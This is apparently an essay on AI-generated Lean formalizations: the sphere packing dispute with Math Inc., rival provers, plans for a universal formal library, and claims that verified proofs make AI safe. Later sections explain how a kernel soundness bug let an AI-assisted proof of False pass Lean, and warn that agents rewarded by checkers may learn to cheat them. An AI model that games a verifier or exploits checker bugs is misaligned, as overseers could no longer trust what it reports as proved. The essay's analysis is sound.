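The maintainers thought this was reasonable because they had never doubted the theorem. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless" for that reason. The participants wanted to understand Viazovska's results better and to build a library for later work. Lee gives examples of such benefits. After Terence Tao and others formalized a theorem about sets in vector spaces, another mathematician improved an exponent in it from 12 to 11 by changing one constant. Updating the Lean proof seems to have been fairly easy, since Lean reports which steps a change breaks.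 In the sphere packing project, the team found a more direct argument for one step while trying to avoid some technical results.

People can do this only with code they can read and change, and Gauss's code made that difficult. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long alongside separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss repeated similar passages instead of turning them into a shared lemma, and proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already had. It also introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, so later proofs that use them have to work directly from the definitions. Birkbeck noticed that one definition, the width of a cusp, was a less general version of Mathlib's own.

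The shortening pass also deleted a general result about modular forms that Gauss had proved. The main theorem didn't need it, but Birkbeck wanted it for Mathlib. When he pointed out the deletion, Poiroux restored the result within an hour. The team found generating the proof easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

The other complaint was about credit and secrecy. "It was our project; we put a lot of work into it," Hariharan told Scientific American. His team had intended part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis. Matthew Ballard, who had remarked in Poiroux's earlier thread on the "monster proof bodies" in the prime number theorem code, called the episode a "drive-by proving". Avigad feared that Math Inc. would present two years of work by mostly early-career researchers as a success for AI alone. He worried more that the company would declare the project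 done, because nobody would then have much reason to improve the code.

Poiroux accepted part of the criticism. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, adding that he could see why it looked as if Math Inc. had deliberately kept its progress secret. Math Inc. shared credit in the announcement and promised to help revise the code publicly. In March Avigad described the community as "cautiously optimistic".

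By autumn he was not. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that Math Inc. "tried to hijack" the project. They say the original team found that cleaning up Gauss's code was more trouble than it was worth, threw it away and started doing the work properly, with plenty of help from AI. In their view, Math Inc.'s effort "contributed nothing to mathematics" beyond demonstrating the technology. This is a little too harsh, since a complete proof at least showed that the team's definitions could support one. But the decision to discard the code is strong evidence that it had little value as a foundation.

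Patrick Massot, a mathematician who has worked on earlier Lean projects, warned that AI companies, "especially MathInc", will turn the field into "a giant radioactive wasteland" (quoted in Baez, 2026, *AI and formalization*). He advised young people to choose less shiny projects. So far the field has fared better than he predicted. The sphere packing team, PNT+ and Kevin Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem all continued after an AI had proved their theorem, but each already had well-known leaders and aims beyond the theorem itself. They therefore provide little evidence about Massot's concern, which was with younger people deciding what to start.

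### Rival systems

Nobody has run Gauss and its competitors under the same conditions, so they are hard to compare. In late 2025, the sphere packing team planned to give several agents the same three tasks, with the same background code and a time limit, and asked the companies for direct access to their models. Only one company was willing and able to take part, so the team postponed the test.

Several rival systems became known for solving single problems, where the system is given a statement and has to find the proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao et al., 2026) summarizes their records. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold the following year. Axiom's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Aristotle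 and AxiomProver have also formalized solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle's public interface lets mathematicians run it inside their own projects and choose which results to submit, whereas Math Inc. made those choices itself in the sphere packing project.

The closest comparison to Gauss's work is Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of copies of a general-purpose Claude model worked on the proof, following a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which major result to prioritize. Anthropic says the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating well. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and shows agents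 what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem so agents can find and reuse it.

| Formalization | Starting material | Lean code | Time | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 (Gauss) | Human blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean | 80,000 lines, cut to 60,000 | 5 days | The project team discarded it |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 (Gauss) | Published paper, probably with the dimension 8 code | About 120,000 lines | 2 weeks | The team is rebuilding only dimension 8 |
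| Fermat's Last Theorem (Claude) | Published proof and Mathlib | 13 million lines | 11 days | Many prerequisites cover only special cases |

Claude's final proof averages about 440 lines for each of its 29,500 theorems, compared with fewer than ten in Mathlib, though the counts may not be strictly comparable. Asher reports that Anthropic accepts that the proof is needlessly long and that Mathlib could not take it as it stands. Buzzard told Anthropic that such proofs were now "robust enough to be built upon", citing this one's many layers. A few weeks later, he and his co-authors wrote that the code probably has little ongoing value. Both judgments can be true if Claude can build on its own lemmas but mathematicians with different goals cannot easily do so.

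Individual mathematicians can now work at the scale of Math Inc.'s February result. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes working with collaborators to formalize a well-known theorem on the equations of fluid flow, which took roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. They also formalized one of his research papers, which is 145 pages long, in about 36 hours. A complete check is more useful to someone who has just written a long paper than it was to Viazovska, because experts had already accepted her theorem for years.

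*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (November 2026), distinguishes this sort of one-off verification from building a reusable library. It is mainly for mathematicians who want the former, and it offers a basic set of prompts for papers of under 150 pages that need nothing outside Mathlib. When Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor began in February and March, they had to design or find special workflows, which they now consider largely unnecessary.

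This puts Math Inc. in a difficult position. Sphere packing was still the result its critics and supporters cited in September and October 2026. By then others had far exceeded it in size and speed, and Anthropic had done so with a general-purpose model. Math Inc. had anticipated part of the problem in its February announcement, where it called organizing, integrating and maintaining formal mathematics "the harder and more consequential challenges".

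*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) provides some independent support for that view. It tested leading models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. The models received informal proofs and had to build any definitions and lemmas missing from the library. Their success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on how well they built this missing material. In dimension 8, people had already supplied much of this material for Gauss.

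### Proposals to formalize all of mathematics

Jared Lichtman has proposed building the missing material for everyone. According to Asher, who supports the plan, Lichtman calls it the Mathematics Autoformalization Project and compares it to the Human Genome Project. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take around 10 billion lines of Lean, and he wants universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments to coordinate the work. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes a similar effort, a $112.5 million contest in which mathematics institutes would compete for grants to formalize all of mathematics within five years.

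Asher argues that without a shared library, every group has to formalize the same foundations again. For example, after an AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, one Lean version of the disproof assumed two results from class field theory and took about 33,000 lines, while another that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. Asher wants a public library, independent of any company, that defines each concept once.

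Compiling the Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Ten billion lines is about 770 times as much code, so at the same rate that machine would need nearly six months. Asher concedes that Lean will need distributed builds and automated maintenance before reaching that scale.

Avigad and colleagues are sympathetic to the goal but alarmed by calls to reach it as quickly as possible. They argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it, and that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none. A huge, unusable library could waste millions of dollars, discourage people from writing a better one and damage the field for decades. They accept that a Lean proof can be valuable for its correctness alone when a result is new and its written proof is hard to follow.

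They do not object to AI-written code in itself. In February, Buzzard had asked other Lean users in *sloplib* (2026) what exactly would be wrong with letting AI write a library. He needed a lot of theory about elliptic curves for his Fermat project, and progress was slow. He expected the AI's code to be very poor, with proofs ten times too long, but still thought the question was worth asking.

Asher and his critics both want a coherent library that people can build on, but they disagree about whether it is safe to produce the code quickly and improve it later. The sphere packing project supports the critics on one point, since repairing Gauss's code was harder than replacing it. But the team is using AI to help replace it, and if that keeps getting easier, a poor first version need not be a lasting technical obstacle. It may be harder to find people to write the second version and institutions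 that will give them credit for it.

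## The case for machine-checked AI reasoning and Szegedy's forecasts

Christian Szegedy wants formal proof to make AI trustworthy beyond mathematics. Audible's notes to a podcast interview, which the podcast site Brapodd dates to 4 May 2026, summarize his view that Lean and autoformalization are "the missing piece for trustworthy AI". The two would form a machine-checkable layer beneath all reasoning, so that people could rely on a proof without reading it. He had already presented this as a path to AI safety on TWIML AI's podcast in September 2025, where he contrasted language models' informal reasoning, which is prone to error and subversion, with provably correct formal reasoning.

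The title of that episode refers to "verifiable superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human scientists and whose conclusions come with such proofs. The company writes of "verified superintelligence" in an undated statement of its aims, Math, Inc.'s *A new dawn*. It imagines agents that learn from formal mathematics, go on to write verified software and scientific models, and eventually provide the scaffolding for "superintelligence aligned by default". The argument rests on four premises:

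1. AI will produce more proofs, code and decisions than people can review.
2. A small kernel can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it.
3. People can state formally the claims they care about.
4. Autoformalization makes all this cheap.

If these hold, people could rely on an AI's conclusions without knowing whether the AI is honest.

### More than anyone can read

Events have already borne out the premise about human review, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function can be zero, and it implies a far smaller error in the prime number theorem than the bound Gauss formalized. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the Lean code is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge's attempts to have Claude write a readable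 version produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone reading 100 pages a day almost seven years to read.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that informal expert review will not scale by itself, and that with Lean, people would need to check only the formal statement.

The labor of writing proofs used to be the main obstacle to formal verification. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls seL4, a verified operating-system core whose engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. Language models can now do much of that work, and the proofs rarely need to be elegant. However, someone has to repair a proof when the code changes, and a badly built one can be too demanding for the checker to process.

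Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make good statements easier to write, though. DARPA's slides, hosted by the Topos Institute, list four challenges for large-scale autoformalization, and the first is whether the formalization is the same as the original.

### When the statement is wrong

Terence Tao had a small mishap of this kind in January 2026, when whole-number division turned n^(3/2) into n^1. For n = 100, this made the term 100 instead of the intended 1,000. Tao wrote that the statement typechecked and "looked" right. After someone pointed out the error, he approved a corrected statement, discarded the AI's proof and opened a new task for the original inequality. The error set the project back very little, and he still considered the tools a net benefit.

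Later lemmas would have exposed the mistake. But no lemmas follow the final claim about a piece of software or an AI system, so a mistake in that claim may surface only in real-world use.

Checking a statement can also be a lot of work. In his November 2026 post for Xena, Kevin Buzzard describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of them contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

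A defender can fairly reply that 5,600 lines is only about 2 percent of the total. Buzzard also offers some support for Szegedy's trust in mathematics to expose wrong statements. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the real group would probably have been missing from the list, and the theorem would have been false. Proving the theorem is a good check on its statement because the classification is so demanding. A proof would not expose a safety claim that is too weak, because weakening a claim makes it easier to prove.

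### Bugs in the checker

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a fault in its kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

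De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel checked parameterized types nested inside other types. A list type, for example, takes the type of its elements as a parameter. When one such type appeared inside another, the kernel built an auxiliary type to check. This auxiliary type omitted any parameter that the type's fields did not mention, so the kernel never checked the value supplied for that parameter. An invalid value could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved. The exploit needed metaprogramming, which is code that builds Lean definitions and can pass them directly to the kernel. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error.

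Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later. The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, by exploiting an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before the report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Lean (2026) also warned that the attack worked against comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

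Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes were found through a deliberate search rather than in proofs that people were relying on.

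For the longer repair, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces a command that exports a project and rechecks it outside the normal system, optionally with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, and proved it consistent. Every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent or the software that runs con-leche is faulty. To guard against faulty software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

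Software around the kernel still matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. De Moura was therefore simplifying a little when he told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that trusting a Lean result requires trusting only the kernel.

AI could make the problem worse if it has a reason to look for bugs. Math, Inc. wants to use verified proofs as rewards in training. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that agents rewarded for getting past a formal checker will learn to cheat it, and could become "superhuman liars". Several independent kernels make cheating much harder, because an invalid proof would have to pass all of them. They don't help if the agent has instead found a weakness in the specification.

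### Buzzard's questions, applied to Gauss

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask before believing a claim that someone has checked a theorem in Lean: whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four.

Lean code already does not always match the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's October release, which Deutscher (2026) covered in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math discoveries in major scientific milestone*, included Lean code for about 290 theorems. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

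Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied the questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved. AI agents did the reading, so the count of 13 is a model's judgment.

For Gauss, the public record gives these answers:

| Question | Strong prime number theorem | Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Sphere packing, dimension 24 |
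|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Math Inc. checked the main statements by hand; about 30 definitions, all basic | People wrote the statement and key definitions and confirmed that Gauss had left them alone | No separate outside review on record |
| Does it compile? | Kim Morrison found an error in one file | Yes | Math Inc. reports a complete proof |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | No axiom audit on record | The project team found only Lean's standard axioms | No axiom audit on record |
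| Could it exploit a kernel bug? | No second check on record | David Renshaw ran a separate checker | No second check on record |

The dimension 8 formalization does best, largely because a human team with its own stake in the result examined the code before the announcement. That check took place five months before the Collatz exploit and used a kernel that still had the bug. But the exploit needed metaprogramming, and the team had specifically looked for code that manipulated Lean. Nobody seriously doubts any of the three theorems. Once someone had updated the code to a recent version of Lean, running the new kernels on it would be an easy extra precaution.

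### Software, and what "safe" would mean

Even when a program has been proved correct, the specification may omit something that people need, and the formal model may differ from the machine that runs the program. *Who watches the watchers* describes a test that found both problems. Claude ran more than 105 million trials on a compression library that had been proved correct in Lean. It found two flaws that did not contradict the proofs: a way to crash the program that the specification did not cover, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that executes Lean programs.

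A proof about an idealized mathematical model may not hold for the software that runs, as differential privacy shows. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. A proof might treat the noise as an exact real number, but computers round, and slides from June (Lean, 2026) describe an attack that used this rounding to break the privacy guarantee. The slides also present SampCert, a project led by Jean-Baptiste Tristan that uses more than 12,000 lines of Lean to prove that programs for generating suitable noise are correct. SampCert uses the Poisson summation formula, which also appears in the sphere packing proof.

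Math Inc. has no comparable program on public record. Its published formalizations are of mathematics, and verified software is still a goal. Its investor Robot cites a formalization of the FRI protocol, which comes closest, but a theorem about a protocol does not establish that any implementation of it is correct.

A formal claim that an AI system is safe would need to look something like this:

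For every environment e in E and every output m that the model could produce, running the system S on e and m never leads to a state in H.

Someone has to define each letter. S must include the model, the software around it and the hardware. E must include the users, attackers and other machines that the system might meet, because the proof doesn't apply to attacks outside E. H, the set of harmful states, is the hardest to define. For example, whether a message deceives someone depends on what that person already believes, and nobody has a formal definition of deception that most people would accept.

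Narrower claims are much more promising. Suppose a small program passes on an agent's requests only if they write to one folder. A proof about that program can cover every request the agent could make without explaining why the agent makes them, though the agent could still write a false report in that folder.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using powerful neural networks mainly to write verified programs, and deploying the programs instead of the networks. This avoids having to prove anything about the network itself, but people still have to decide what the program should do. In his tests, AI produced code with a valid proof 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 percent in Lean. Current models probably do better. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

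Math, Inc. recognizes the difficulty in principle. It distinguishes verification (a solution meets its formal specification) from validation (it meets the informal requirements of the task). It promises systems that do both in a "guaranteed manner", but doesn't explain how anyone could guarantee validation. "Aligned by default" therefore doesn't follow from the argument, since an AI could prove that every step of a terrible plan will work.

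### The bet with Chollet

Szegedy has also predicted when AI would overtake human mathematicians. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, recalls that Szegedy warned of a "supermathematician" about five years earlier, but gives no target date. Szegedy's clearest dated forecast is his bet with François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the ARC reasoning tests. According to Audible's notes, the bet is that AI will reach "superhuman mathematician level by 2026".

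That is too vague to settle a bet, and the notes don't include the stakes, a date for the wager or a test for who won. They are not very precise elsewhere either. According to the notes, Gauss took two weeks over the prime number theorem, but Math Inc. says it took three.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a much clearer bet in March 2025. He wagered at 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt is the judge. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

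Szegedy was wrong if "by 2026" means before the year began. Even in June 2026, the best AI model solved only 6 of the 10 problems in First Proof, a test of unseen research questions. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the models fell short of top mathematicians. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still described AI as "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academics.

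That judgment was out of date within weeks. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is intractable in general. Scott Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. So Szegedy was right if "by 2026" means by the end of 2026 and a mathematician's level means the ability to prove hard theorems.

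A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that proposes a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists were still checking it. If the proof is correct, the Riemann hypothesis will be weaker evidence that AI can do what no human can, though Szegedy's case doesn't depend on any single theorem.

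Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, say that models still struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, because the ones they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Maksym Radziwill complained to Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof does not answer the question "why?" at all.

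These are good reasons not to call AI superhuman at mathematics as a whole, but they are less reliable as predictions. In the same July interview, Buzzard said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and that limit lasted only a few months. A longer or harder proof would not, however, answer the objection about understanding.

### Did formal methods get AI there?

In his 2020 plan, Szegedy proposed using formal mathematics both to check AI's reasoning and to train AI to become superhuman. The checking has gone much as he hoped. When Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, someone had checked it in Lean before Buzzard woke up the next morning. By Buzzard's account, a colleague sent him another AI counterexample that month as a 12-page document. Buzzard replied that he did not read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version,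 which arrived four hours later.

Lean was the only realistic way to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Although nobody yet understood the proof's many steps, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon had each compiled it by the end of the first day. Sutherland had also run it through a variant of Lean.

The evidence for the training role is weaker. General-purpose models found many of these results in ordinary mathematical language, and people or other models formalized them afterwards. More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with no Lean code, which suggests that the model did not need Lean to do the research. Three of those papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, which supports the case for checking. It is unclear how much the laboratories used formal proofs in training these models, so Szegedy may be more right than the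 finished papers suggest.

His emphasis on a huge formal library looks less well placed. According to Audible's notes, the interview moved from the bet to what AI still lacked in May, which was better verification and a much larger repository of formal mathematics. The interview also covered making Mathlib 100 to 1,000 times bigger. By Hales's count, Mathlib had only 2.5 million lines in October, when OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost seven times as long as the library.
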